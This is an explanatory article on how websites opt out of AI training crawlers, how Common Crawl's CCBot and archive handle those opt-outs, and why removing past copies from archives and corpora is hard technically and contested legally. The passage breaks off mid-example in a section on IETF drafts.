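# Removing past web content from AI training data after a website opts out: how it works, whether it is justified, and what it costs in model quality

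## What does a website's opt-out from AI crawlers cover, and what does it leave behind?

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on very large collections of text, much of it from web pages that automated programs have copied over many years. Since 2023, a growing number of website owners have refused to let AI companies copy their pages. This refusal, called an opt-out, applies to future visits. By itself, it does not remove the copies that already exist in public archives and in the text collections that developers make from them. Retroactive removal means taking those earlier copies out of the training data as well. Publishers and AI developers disagree about how far an opt-out should reach, and researchers have begun to measure what a model loses when opt-outs are applied to all past years.

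### From web page to model

A news article from 2016 can end up in AI training data through a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and saves copies of them. Much of the text in language models comes from CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation that gives its copies of the web to anyone who wants them. When CCBot follows a link to the article and downloads it, Common Crawl adds it to its crawl archive, a dated collection of web pages that goes back to 2008. In *Balancing Discovery and Privacy*, written for the foundation, Xue (2024) explained that the archive files keep the technical headers the web server sent with each page as well as the visible text. If CCBot returns to the article in later years, the archive gains another dated copy from each visit.

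Raw archive files are full of duplicates, menus, advertisements and spam, so companies and research groups filter them and keep the better text as a training corpus. For example, the AI company Hugging Face made the public corpus FineWeb-Edu from Common Crawl's archive in 2024 by keeping pages that an automatic classifier rated as educational. Developers measure the size of a corpus in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

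Few teams build a training corpus from scratch. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* reports that many developers of image generators have relied on LAION-5B, an existing table of more than five billion image links and captions. Assembling another such table would be an enormous task, so the choices made by one group of builders affect many models.

The next step is pretraining, the main stage of training. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. After some further training, the developer releases the model. It contains the parameters but not the corpus, although models can memorise some passages well enough to reproduce them word for word.

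Several organisations may have handled the 2016 article by this point. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026), which summarises a two-day 2024 workshop of AI companies, publishers and engineers, describes crawling by someone other than the AI developer as very common. A newspaper addresses its opt-out to the crawler's operator, but the decision to train on the article comes later and is often made by a different organisation that never visited the newspaper's site.

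### How a site refuses

Most sites that refuse AI crawlers do so in robots.txt, a public text file at the top level of the site (example.com/robots.txt, say) that lists which pages named crawlers may fetch. The software engineer Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in September 2022. A refusal can be three lines long:

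```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name the crawlers, OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. The slash in the last line stands for every address on the site. To leave the press releases open, a site operator could add the line "Allow: /press/", because a crawler must follow the most specific rule that matches an address.

A crawler that does not find its own name looks for rules under an asterisk, which apply to all crawlers not named. This file has no such rules, so search engines can keep visiting, as can any AI crawler the operator does not know about. A change to the file should take effect quickly because, under the standard, crawlers should not rely on a saved copy for more than 24 hours.

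Nothing forces a crawler to obey robots.txt. Under *RFC 9309*, the 2022 standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, crawlers "are requested to honor" the file's rules, but the standard states that "These rules are not a form of access authorization." A web server sends pages to a crawler that ignores the file just as it does to a reader. An owner who wants to keep crawlers out has to use a password or block their network addresses. Participants at the 2024 workshop complained most that they could not monitor whether AI companies follow sites' stated preferences, and Nottingham and Krishnan report that some of them saw this distrust as the main reason address blocking has spread. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that most of the largest American and European model developers have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose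 AI, which commits signatories to follow machine-readable preferences.

Robots.txt also covers less than many site owners suppose. Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*, reported that Gary Illyes of Google, who co-wrote the 2022 standard, said in a company video in October 2026 that the file covers crawling but not how anyone uses the content afterwards. AI companies have nonetheless begun to put statements about use into the same file. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, describes Google-Extended as a switch for pages that Google's crawlers collect, although it looks like the name of a crawler. A site that disallows it refuses the use of those pages for training Google's Gemini models and for supporting Gemini's answers, but stays in Google Search.

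Websites may get a single robots.txt entry for refusing AI training by all participating companies at once. Kelley, who works at Anthropic, proposed this entry, the training preference token, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft of October 30, 2026. The operator writes "__usage_ai-training" where the crawler's name would otherwise go. Before the proposal, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, operators had to identify each provider's crawler and maintain separate rules for it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day of the draft, and OpenAI calls its support a "voluntary effort". The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, though Cooper expects that adoption by four companies of this size could make it the standard in practice.

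### A newspaper that opted out in August 2023

CCBot visited the website of a hypothetical regional newspaper, the Northport Gazette, from 2014 onwards and saved its articles each year. In August 2023 the publisher added the three lines above to the site's robots.txt.

Real newspapers did much the same that month. Editor & Publisher carried a report that the New York Times had blocked GPTBot as early as August 17. *Major media organizations are putting up “do not enter” signs for ChatGPT* (Jones, 2023) lists CNN, Reuters and the Chicago Tribune among the outlets that followed.

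Publishers could hardly have used robots.txt to refuse OpenAI much sooner, because the company introduced GPTBot, the crawler name they needed to list, only in August 2023. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) points out that OpenAI had already trained its flagship model by then. The training text for ChatGPT, at its launch in late 2022, ran to September 2021, almost two years before the first GPTBot blocks. Most publishers also lacked a motive to block earlier, because they had not foreseen that anyone would train a chatbot on their pages. The prospect of payment arose only in the summer of 2023, when OpenAI agreed to pay the Associated Press for its stories. Jones suggested that publishers who blocked GPTBot might be pressing for similar deals.

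Old robots.txt files show the same timing. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) collected monthly snapshots from 2016 to March 2025 for the 20 sites that lost the most pages when the researchers removed opted-out content from FineWeb-Edu. Most were news, science and health sites. The snapshots show blocks against Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, as early as 2021. OpenAI's crawler appeared in the files from mid-2023, and those of more large technology companies by mid-2024. Blocking has since become common. In a 2026 tally, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news industry's standards body IPTC, 41.3% of the sites checked refused CCBot.

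If both crawlers comply with the Gazette's three lines, they stop visiting the site. GPTBot then collects no articles from September 2023 onwards for OpenAI, and Common Crawl's new releases contain nothing from the Gazette's site. The crawlers also miss later corrections to old articles. Some people use Common Crawl to build search indexes, and Xue warned site owners that blocking CCBot could make their pages harder to find in those indexes.

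A good deal remains out of the block's reach:

- Common Crawl's archive still holds the Gazette's articles from 2014 to August 2023. As Fan and colleagues note, the foundation applies opt-outs only at the moment of crawling.
- Research groups and companies have already made training corpora from that archive. Their copies sit on machines that neither the Gazette nor Common Crawl controls.
- Models that developers trained on those corpora keep whatever they learned from the articles.
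- Other websites have republished some of the articles under their own, more permissive robots.txt files.
- Crawlers that the Gazette did not name, or that ignore the file, may have copies of their own and can go on making more.

A robots.txt file applies only to the site that hosts it, so a site's opt-out doesn't cover copies of its articles on news aggregators or blogs. Fan and colleagues looked for long word-for-word matches with nytimes.com in FineWeb-Edu before and after they removed every site that refused AI crawlers. The share of documents with such a match fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. When they inspected the remaining matches by hand, they found that many were republished Times material.

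The Gazette attached no objection to any of the older copies, because in 2014 it had nothing to object to. Some workshop participants worried about this kind of content, because an opt-out system treats anything with no stated preference as available, including everything people published before they knew that language models existed.

### Deleting pages, leaving them out, changing the model

A publisher that asks for the "removal" of its old articles could mean any of three things, and different people would have to do each one.

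Common Crawl could delete the Gazette's pages from its past releases. Anyone who downloaded the archive afterwards would get it without those pages, including historians and linguists with no interest in AI. People who had already downloaded the archive would still have the pages.

A developer could instead leave the archive alone and drop the Gazette from its next training corpus. It would check each page's web address against a list of sites that refuse AI crawlers today and discard the matches, whatever year the pages were copied. Fan and colleagues did this to FineWeb-Edu, calling the filtered version compliant and the original non-compliant. A developer needs nobody's permission to do this, but it changes only the models that developer trains afterwards, and other users of the archive can still use the Gazette's pages.

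The developer could also try to alter a model that has already learned from the Gazette. This is a different technical problem, because training spreads each article's influence across parameters that the model uses as a whole, so nobody can isolate the Gazette's share and erase it. The developer has to train again without the articles or try methods from "machine unlearning", a research field that studies how to suppress what a model has learned from particular data. For old crawl copies, retroactive removal means removing them from the archive and the corpus, and does not include unlearning.

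### Which day's robots.txt?

A developer who wants to respect the Gazette's wishes still has to choose which date's robots.txt to follow. Suppose CCBot copied an article in 2016, a research group built a corpus from the archive in the spring of 2023, and a company trains a model on that corpus in 2025. The Gazette's robots.txt did not mention AI on either of the first two dates, but it contained the block by the time of training. If the developer follows the 2025 version, the article is removed from the corpus along with everything else from the Gazette's site. Under either earlier version, the article stays.

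Organizations check for opt-outs at different times. Common Crawl reads a site's robots.txt file when it copies the site. Microsoft has announced that it will honour the training preference token "as it crawls" from February 1, 2027, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Fan and colleagues used robots.txt files from January 2025, close to the date of training, for a corpus that Hugging Face had published the year before.

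Spawning, a company that runs a registry of opt-outs, argues that developers should check for opt-outs at the time of training, because owners can withdraw consent at any time. It has an interest in the answer, since its registry supplies permissions at that moment, but it acknowledges that going back to robots.txt for each of a billion media links would take a great deal of extra time and computation. Its argument also fits images better than text. An image dataset such as LAION-5B consists of links, so a developer has to fetch every picture again before training and can check for a refusal then. A text corpus already contains the words, so the developer has no need to visit the Gazette again and must add the check as a separate step. That step takes less work than the one Spawning describes, because a single robots.txt file covers all the pages of a site.

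Even the latest of these readings goes out of date. Nottingham and Krishnan note that developers take a long time to build a model and cannot easily update it when preferences change. A newspaper that opts out a week after training ends therefore has to wait for the next model.

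## How does Common Crawl's CCBot opt-out work?

The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007. Common Crawl says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its goal is to let everyone, not just big companies, do research on a copy of the web. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the Elbaz family's trust is the main funder and that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the donors. The News Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers, says in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) that over 60% of the funds donated in 2024 came from donors with close ties to AI companies or data brokers.

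CCBot now makes one large crawl a month. The October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that CCBot ran from August 7 to August 20 and saved 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, a host being a single server name such as news.example.com. About a third of the page addresses were new to CCBot. By Common Crawl's count, the full archive now holds more than 300 billion pages.

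Each crawl saves only a sample of most websites' pages, and Common Crawl uses rankings of how well other domains link to a site to guide what CCBot collects. In Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, Suganthan Mohanadasan, who co-founded a search-marketing agency, found that CCBot had saved two pages of his own small site in August 2025 and 55 in July 2026. A page's absence from one month's crawl is therefore weak evidence that its owner opted out.

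AI developers start from this archive because it is free and the crawling is already done. The public corpora C4, RefinedWeb, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb all come from it. According to Search Engine Journal, the Mozilla Foundation found that 64% of the language models it examined from 2019 to 2023 had trained on Common Crawl data in some form. Filtered Common Crawl text made up roughly 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Outsiders can't give a similar figure for today's leading models, because their developers stopped disclosing the mix around 2023.

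### From robots.txt to a skipped page

To keep CCBot out of a whole site, an owner needs only the "User-agent: CCBot" and "Disallow: /" lines from the Gazette's file, as Common Crawl's *CCBot* page confirms. The crawler works through these steps:

1. Common Crawl's software picks candidate addresses from its database of known pages, sorts them by host and distributes them among its crawling servers.
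2. CCBot downloads the host's robots.txt. Common Crawl keeps a copy of this file alongside the month's pages.
3. CCBot looks for a group of rules under its own name and, failing that, for the general group under the asterisk. If it finds neither, the whole site is open to it.
4. It compares each candidate address with the rules in the group. Where two rules match, the longer one decides.
5. It skips the pages that the rules disallow and downloads the others. It saves the page as the server sends it, without running any scripts, and cuts off whatever exceeds 5 mebibytes.

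Tobitt reports that lawyers for Digital Content Next, a trade body for American digital publishers, questioned in June 2026 whether Common Crawl complies with opt-out instructions. Common Crawl's archive is public, so anyone can check whether it follows robots.txt. The BBC's robots.txt blocks CCBot, and Search Engine Journal found only three records from bbc.com in the July 2026 crawl, which contains 2.14 billion pages. This is good evidence that Common Crawl respects the BBC's block, but not that it does the same for every other site.

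A more common problem is a file that names the wrong crawler. Suppose the Northport Gazette had published this robots.txt in August 2023, instead of the three lines that block both GPTBot and CCBot:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
Allow: /subscribers/help/
```

GPTBot stays away from the whole site because the Gazette's robots.txt has a group of rules for it. The file has no group for CCBot, so CCBot follows the rules under the asterisk. It skips /subscribers/crossword because the "Disallow" rule matches. It downloads /subscribers/help/billing because both rules match and the "Allow" rule is longer. No rule matches /news/harbour-plan, so CCBot downloads that article too, as it would nearly everything else the Gazette publishes.

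The harbour article then appears in Common Crawl's next release and can pass from there into a public training corpus. Any developer can train on that corpus, including OpenAI, even though the Gazette blocks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. To keep future articles out of Common Crawl, the Gazette would have to block CCBot in its robots.txt file too.

### Crawl delay, nofollow and long files

Site owners who object to the load that crawlers put on their servers, but not to the copying, can slow CCBot down instead of blocking it. The line "Crawl-delay: 2" under CCBot's name limits it to one page request every two seconds, or 43,200 pages a day. Without such a line, CCBot waits a few seconds between requests, and it slows down further when the server returns errors or reports too many requests.

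A site owner can accidentally unblock CCBot by setting a crawl delay for it. Suppose a site's robots.txt disallows everything in the general group (*) and has a separate CCBot group containing only a crawl delay. Under the 2022 standard for robots.txt, CCBot follows its own group and ignores the general one. Its own group disallows nothing, so CCBot may copy the entire site, with a delay between requests. To keep the block, the owner has to repeat "Disallow: /" in the CCBot group.

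Nofollow is a label that a web author can attach to a link, mainly to stop search engines from counting the link in favour of the page it points to. CCBot currently respects the label, but this doesn't protect the linked page, because CCBot can still reach it through an ordinary link on another site. Common Crawl also hasn't ruled out ignoring nofollow in future when discovering links.

Common Crawl says only that CCBot will "periodically" check whether robots.txt has changed, which does not commit it to the standard's 24-hour limit. In April 2026, the News Media Alliance asked the foundation to explain what "periodically" means. Crawls last about two weeks, so the time between checks affects whether a block added in the first days keeps the rest of the site out of that month's crawl.

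A crawler may stop reading a very long robots.txt file before it gets to the end. Xue notes that the standard requires crawlers to process only the first 500 kibibytes, roughly half a million characters. Hardly any site comes near that length, but an owner who lists many thousands of separate addresses should put the CCBot group near the top.

Publishers can also state a refusal outside robots.txt, such as through the TDM Reservation Protocol. The server sends the header "tdm-reservation: 1" with each page to reserve the rights to text and data mining. CCBot could still collect the page, but the archive files keep the header, so people who use the archive can respect it. As Xue wrote, Common Crawl had no way in early 2024 to detect refusals in separate files, such as the ai.txt file that Spawning promoted.

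### Checking that a visitor is CCBot

Any program can call itself CCBot when it requests a page, and Common Crawl warns that some crawlers do so falsely. A site owner who finds "CCBot/2.0" in the server's log after blocking it in robots.txt should check where the request came from before concluding that Common Crawl ignored the block.

The check takes two look-ups in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and network addresses. In Common Crawl's example, a visit comes from the address 18.97.14.84. The owner first looks up the name for that address and gets 18-97-14-84.crawl.commoncrawl.org, then looks up the address for that name and should get 18.97.14.84 again. The second look-up is needed because whoever controls a network address can attach almost any name to it, including one that ends in commoncrawl.org, but only Common Crawl can make a name under that domain point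 back to the address.

This method does not work for visits over IPv6, the newer and longer type of network address, because Common Crawl provides no reverse names for its IPv6 range. An owner who relies on the two look-ups alone could therefore mistake the real CCBot for an impostor. For IPv6 visits, the owner has to compare the visitor's address with the ranges that Common Crawl publishes in a machine-readable file, which listed 21 older-style addresses and one IPv6 range as of November 2024. This limitation matters more since March 2026, when Common Crawl saw a "dramatic increase" in downloads over IPv6 after a change in its software.

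### Blocks that the owner did not set

Many websites sit behind a content delivery network, a company that passes pages from the site's server to its visitors and filters out unwanted traffic. The network can block CCBot even if the site's owner never chose to. Cloudflare, one such company, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains since July 1, 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. It has also supplied a ready-made robots.txt to 3.8 million domains whose owners had never written one.

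The network can do this through robots.txt or a firewall. If it publishes a robots.txt on the site's behalf, the owner can see the rule by opening the file. A firewall can reject CCBot's requests even when robots.txt allows them. To find such a block, the owner can request the homepage once under CCBot's name and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the responses.

Common Crawl has begun to campaign against these defaults. In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, a guide for search marketers, Burns (2026) says they "silently block" crawlers that collect training data, and urges sites to let the crawlers in. Burns works for Common Crawl, which needs the pages, and Mohanadasan's agency sells advice on being visible to AI, so both have reason to present blocks as mistakes. Neither says how many site owners are unaware that they block crawlers. Roughly 492,000 sites name CCBot in robots.txt,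 and about 95% of them block it, but the figure does not separate deliberate refusals from defaults.

A developer who removes old copies of every site whose robots.txt now blocks CCBot will remove content from some owners who never objected to AI training. The developer will also keep content from sites that block CCBot only through a firewall, because that block doesn't appear in their robots.txt files.

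### The Opt-Out Registry

Some publishers have gone beyond robots.txt and sent Common Crawl legal letters. On September 17, 2025, the foundation announced the Opt-Out Registry, a public list of these requests. It promised to include every legal request it had received and to add new ones as they arrived (Common Crawl, 2025). A robots.txt block alone therefore does not put a site on the list.

The registry consists largely of news publishers. Tobitt found the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Washington Post, the Associated Press, Reuters and Le Monde on it. A single entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news websites. In its April 2026 letter, the alliance asked Common Crawl to add domains as varied as cnn.com, miamiherald.com, allrecipes.com, gunsandammo.com and the site of the Claxton Enterprise, a local paper. A single request can also cover many subdomains,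 each of which would otherwise need its own robots.txt file. For example, the request from Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias, covers fandom.com "and all of its subdomains".

The registry informs people who download the archive about opt-outs but does not require them to act on them. In its announcement, Common Crawl said that many users did not know about the legal notices and that it wanted to alert them to material that owners had asked it to exclude from its crawls. It did not tell users to leave that material out of their training data. The News Media Alliance understood Common Crawl to say that it does tell users this, but the alliance found no such instruction in the registry. It also pointed out that the link to the registry was one of 27 at the bottom of the foundation's homepage.

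The alliance asked for a clear warning that using listed content for AI without permission would breach Common Crawl's terms of use. The terms at the time instead required users to cover the foundation's losses from legal claims over the use of crawled pages to develop and train AI systems, so Common Crawl evidently expected its users to use the pages that way.

A developer can still use the registry as a list of domains to drop from a corpus, including their pages from earlier years, but the announcement does not require anyone to do so. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026), the foundation's executive director, said that work on the registry was continuing. By September 2026, Common Crawl's website menu listed it as the "Opt-Out Ledger".

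### What else a block stops, and what it leaves open

Common Crawl published its August 2026 crawl on August 24, so blocking CCBot the next day would affect the September release at the earliest. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, even when Common Crawl agrees to remove URLs, it filters them out of later crawls and its public search tools but does not edit the published files.

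Blocking CCBot also stops uses that the owner may not object to. CCBot makes one copy for everyone, so an owner can't use robots.txt to allow it for linguists but exclude it for AI developers. The site drops out of research data as well as search indexes. More than 10,000 papers cite Common Crawl, including a recent study by Garbers and Gregory that uses company websites to track the spread of AI among European companies. Ansar, Sperotto and Holz warn in *Web Crawl Refusals* that growing hostility to crawlers undermines this kind of work. If news sites leave and company marketing pages stay, the data will also be less representative of the web.

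The training preference token of October 2026 could in principle separate these purposes, since a website can use it to refuse AI training without refusing the crawler's visit. Common Crawl has not said it will honour the token. It took part in the IETF's discussions on AI preferences earlier in the year, but had not announced anything about the token on its blog as of November 24, 2026. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* does not list Common Crawl among the token's backers. The four AI companies that back the token have not promised to stop using sources such as Common Crawl, an objection the advertising executive Paul Bannister raised in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

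For now, the token cannot replace a CCBot rule. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, explains that a crawler that does not recognize the token skips it, as it would the name of any other unknown crawler. If the Gazette used only the token, CCBot would keep copying its articles. A developer who wanted to respect the Gazette's preference would then have to look it up separately, perhaps in the robots.txt files that Common Crawl stores with each crawl.

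## Can pages be removed from Common Crawl's past archives?

Common Crawl could delete the Northport Gazette's old articles from its archive, but this would be laborious, and the foundation says it does not edit files after publishing them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl instead hides the pages from its search tools, but anyone who downloads the files still gets the articles.

### How the archive stores a page

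Common Crawl publishes each crawl as a set of compressed files in WARC, a standard format that libraries also use for web archives. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 100,000 WARC files, which hold 2.2 billion pages and take up 87.78 tebibytes. The average file therefore contains about 22,000 pages and is a little under a gigabyte.

Common Crawl stores each page as its own record in a WARC file, with the address, the time of CCBot's visit and the web server's full response. It compresses each record separately, so a program can fetch and unpack one page without downloading the rest of the file, according to the documentation of ccrawl, an independent tool for reading the archive.

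The program finds the page through an index. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* gives the example of a page from the foundation's own website that CCBot saved on October 16, 2025. The index entry contains the name of the WARC file, the position where the record starts (byte 160,581,106) and the record's length (12,695 bytes). The program then requests only those bytes from the server. Each crawl also has a second index, described in Common Crawl's *URL Index*, which stores the same details in a table.

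The Gazette's articles may also be in several other places. For every WARC file, Common Crawl makes a WET file with the plain text of the pages and a WAT file with their metadata. It also runs CC-NEWS, a separate archive of news articles that dates back to 2016 and grows daily. The crawls from 2008 to 2012 use an older format (Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel, replying to Quanyi, 2025, *Looking for 2008–2013 Common Crawl data*), so a removal program written for WARC files would not work on them. Amazon hosts the archive, and in April 2026 Common Crawl put a second copy of that month's crawl on Hugging Face as an experiment.

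### Four ways to remove a page

Common Crawl could respond to a removal request in four ways:

| Method | What Common Crawl changes | Where the page remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the file without the record | The WARC file and the positions in both indexes | WET and WAT files, unless Common Crawl remakes them; copies that others hold |
| Blank the record | The WARC file | The same places; the indexes also keep the page's address and date |
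| Drop the index entry | Both indexes | The WARC, WET and WAT files; copies that others hold |
| Publish an exclusion list | Nothing in the archive | Everywhere, until users remove it themselves |

Rewriting a file moves everything after the deleted record. If Common Crawl cut the 12,695 bytes in the example above, the next record would start at byte 160,581,106 instead of byte 160,593,801. The index entries for all later pages in the file would point to the wrong place, and Common Crawl would have to correct thousands of them. Researchers who had saved the old positions would have to look up the new ones.

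Blanking avoids this problem. Common Crawl would replace the record with filler of the same length, so every other page stays where it was. It would still have to upload a new version of the whole file. The new version would no longer match the old one byte for byte, which matters to people who check that their copy is identical to the original.

Both methods require handling a lot of data to make a small deletion. Suppose one crawl contains 5,000 of the Gazette's articles, each about as long as the record in the example and each in a different WARC file. Common Crawl would have to replace all 5,000 files, about 4.8 terabytes, to remove roughly 63 megabytes, and repeat this for every other crawl that includes the Gazette. Combining requests would save much of this work, because one new version of a file can leave out pages from hundreds of publishers. One pass through the whole archive could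 handle all the requests received so far, but later requests would need another pass.

Dropping the index entry takes much less work, but it does little to keep a page out of AI training. People who build a training corpus usually read whole files, so they don't need the index. Anyone who kept an old copy of the index can also still use it to fetch the page. This option doesn't exist for CC-NEWS, which has no address index.

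An exclusion list doesn't change the archive, but people who downloaded the files years ago can apply it to their own copies. The other methods don't affect those copies.

### What Common Crawl does

Common Crawl removes entries from its index and publishes an exclusion list, the Opt-Out Registry. Skrenta (2025) wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that the foundation cannot edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity".

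The WARC format allows records to be removed, so "cannot" is too strong. Software can write a valid WARC file that lacks a given record, and blanking the record instead would keep the index positions intact. Common Crawl's terms of use also let it remove any crawled content at any time and for any reason, PPC Land (2026) reports. The obstacles are the resources removal would take and the archivists' principle that a published file should stay as it is. Skrenta mentions both, describing a small team in charge of "many petabytes" (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and calling the foundation's approach standard practice in large-scale web archiving.

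This approach affects small users more than AI developers. A historian who looks up one Gazette article in the index will not find it, but a company that downloads the complete crawl will still get every article. The publisher will not find the article in the index either, and may conclude that Common Crawl has deleted it.

### Requests from newspapers and the Danish Rights Alliance

The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its content in July 2023, according to PPC Land, and the foundation agreed. In July 2024 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other copyright holders, began making similar requests. Common Crawl's attorney told the alliance in December 2024 that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". The foundation gave at least one other publisher rising figures of 50%, then 70%, then 80%.

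The Atlantic's investigation "The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work", published on November 4, 2025, reported that articles from the New York Times and the Danish publishers were still available in the archive, and that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers. The foundation's index search had also returned "no captures" for sites whose pages were still in the files.

The dates on the files were further evidence, and strong evidence. PPC Land reports that content files in the archive showed no modifications since 2016. Common Crawl can't remove a record without uploading a new version of the file, and the storage service gives each new version a new date. An old date therefore means nobody has removed anything from that file since, and outsiders can repeat the check.

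Skrenta replied the same day and called the accusation of lying false. He did not dispute that the pages were still in the files, and his account of how Common Crawl handles requests implies that they were. He wrote that the index tools are for efficient search and do not legally confirm that a page is gone. According to him, a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl generates the index and does not show what the archive stores. He added that nobody at the foundation had ever claimed the work was "instantaneous or complete".

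He did not explain what the percentages measured. They may have referred to addresses that Common Crawl had hidden from its index or blocked from future crawls, but they can't have referred to pages deleted from WARC files if the foundation never edits those files. A publisher who read that half of its content "has been removed" from an archive would naturally have thought those pages had been deleted, so the complaint that Common Crawl misled publishers has some merit, even if nobody there meant to deceive them.

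It is also unclear whether articles were removed from the old files in a Dutch case. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports an announcement by BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy organisation, that Common Crawl was removing more than two million news articles from its database. BREIN made the announcement in November 2025, the same month Skrenta wrote that the foundation could not edit published files. If Common Crawl followed its usual procedure, it removed the articles from its index and left them out of later crawls, but they stayed in the old files.

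### The letters of 2026

Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 American publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, backed a letter sent by the News/Media Alliance on April 29. The alliance asked for changes to the registry and the terms of use, and demanded that Common Crawl remove content from its archive whenever a publisher requests it. Some of its members had requested removal more than two and a half years earlier, without result. In the alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, its president, Danielle Coffey, complained that Common Crawl was failing to honour opt-outs for "content already taken".

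Digital Content Next went further and sent a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that often comes before a lawsuit. Digital Applied (2026) dates the letter to June 3. The trade body's members include the Associated Press, the New York Times, Bloomberg and NPR, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*. In the letter, the trade body demands that Common Crawl immediately stop scraping, keeping or sharing its members' protected content and remove what is already in the datasets.

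The letter's central legal claim is that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". On this view, Common Crawl needed permission before it copied an article, whether or not the publisher had opted out. It would then not matter when the Gazette blocked the crawler in robots.txt, because the 2016 copy would have needed permission when it was made. The letter accuses Common Crawl of infringing copyright both by making its datasets and by giving them to AI companies while knowing how those companies would use them.

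Tobitt reports that the lawyers also wrote that Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed it was carrying out publishers' instructions, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems prevented it. They were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. That claim depends on what Common Crawl told particular publishers, what it knew at the time and whether those publishers relied on it, regardless of whether the copying itself was lawful. The emails with the percentages could therefore be important evidence. The cost explanation described in the letter also differs from Skrenta's public explanation, because a removal that is too expensive is still possible.

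Part of the argument concerns subscriber-only articles. Skrenta denies that CCBot goes "behind paywalls", and it doesn't log in to any site. But some news sites send the full article to every visitor, then use a script in the browser to hide the text from non-subscribers. CCBot doesn't run scripts, so it saves the full text. Skrenta's denial is accurate if a paywall means a login, but subscriber-only articles from these sites can still end up in the archive.

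Skrenta declined to comment on the letter to Tobitt. On June 8 he told a Common Crawl forum that the foundation was helping to develop open standards that let websites state their preferences about AI. Such standards may help with future crawls, but they do not address the demand to delete old pages. The previous November he had told The Atlantic that publishers should not have put their content on the internet if they didn't want it there.

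The dispute appears unresolved as of early December 2026. By late November, Common Crawl had published no blog post about the letter or about deleting old pages, and no lawsuit by Digital Content Next against the foundation appears to have become public. Common Crawl has continued its monthly releases. A publisher that wants old pages removed can email the address Common Crawl gives for opt-out requests, but the foundation's FAQ, as of January 2026, covered only how to block CCBot from future visits.

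### Copies outside Common Crawl's control

Even if Common Crawl deleted all of the Gazette's articles, any copies in C4 and FineWeb would remain, because these corpora store the text themselves. Google researchers made C4 from the April 2019 crawl. A developer who downloaded C4 after the deletion would still receive any Gazette articles in it.

Other people then make new corpora from these. A dataset page on Hugging Face describes a cleaned version of the Dutch part of mC4, the multilingual edition of C4. Cleaning reduced the text from 277 gigabytes to 151. An article from a Dutch newspaper could thus pass from Common Crawl to mC4 and then to the cleaned version, with a different organisation responsible at each stage. The newspaper would have to find out that each organisation had the article, then send each one a separate request.

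Complete copies of the archive files exist elsewhere too. For the Norvig Web Data Science Award, a data analysis contest, the organisers provided the entire March 2014 crawl on a computing cluster at SURFsara, a Dutch supercomputing centre. According to Wikipedia's article *Common Crawl*, the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, also mirrors the foundation's archive.

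Deleting pages from Common Crawl's archive would therefore affect only the corpora that developers build from it afterwards. To remove articles from an existing corpus, rights holders have to go to whoever hosts it. BREIN did this in a separate case, reported in MultiLingual's *Copyright Foundation Takes Down Unauthorized Dutch AI Training Dataset*, and got a Dutch dataset of tens of thousands of books and millions of lines from news articles taken offline. It then began trying to identify models that developers might already have trained on the dataset.

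## Do web standards and copyright law make an opt-out apply to earlier copies?

Publishers have asked Common Crawl to delete old pages, and whether anyone must comply depends mainly on copyright law. Under the IETF's draft standard for AI preferences, changing robots.txt does not affect earlier copies. European copyright law may require a developer to respect an opt-out made after the crawl, but lawyers can read the relevant article in two ways. In the United States, an opt-out has no fixed role in the developers' main legal defence. The United Kingdom has no opt-out rule for commercial training.

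### The draft rule on changes to robots.txt

The IETF's AI Preferences working group is drafting a vocabulary of uses that a site can allow or refuse, and a method for attaching those choices to web pages. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a new kind of line for robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
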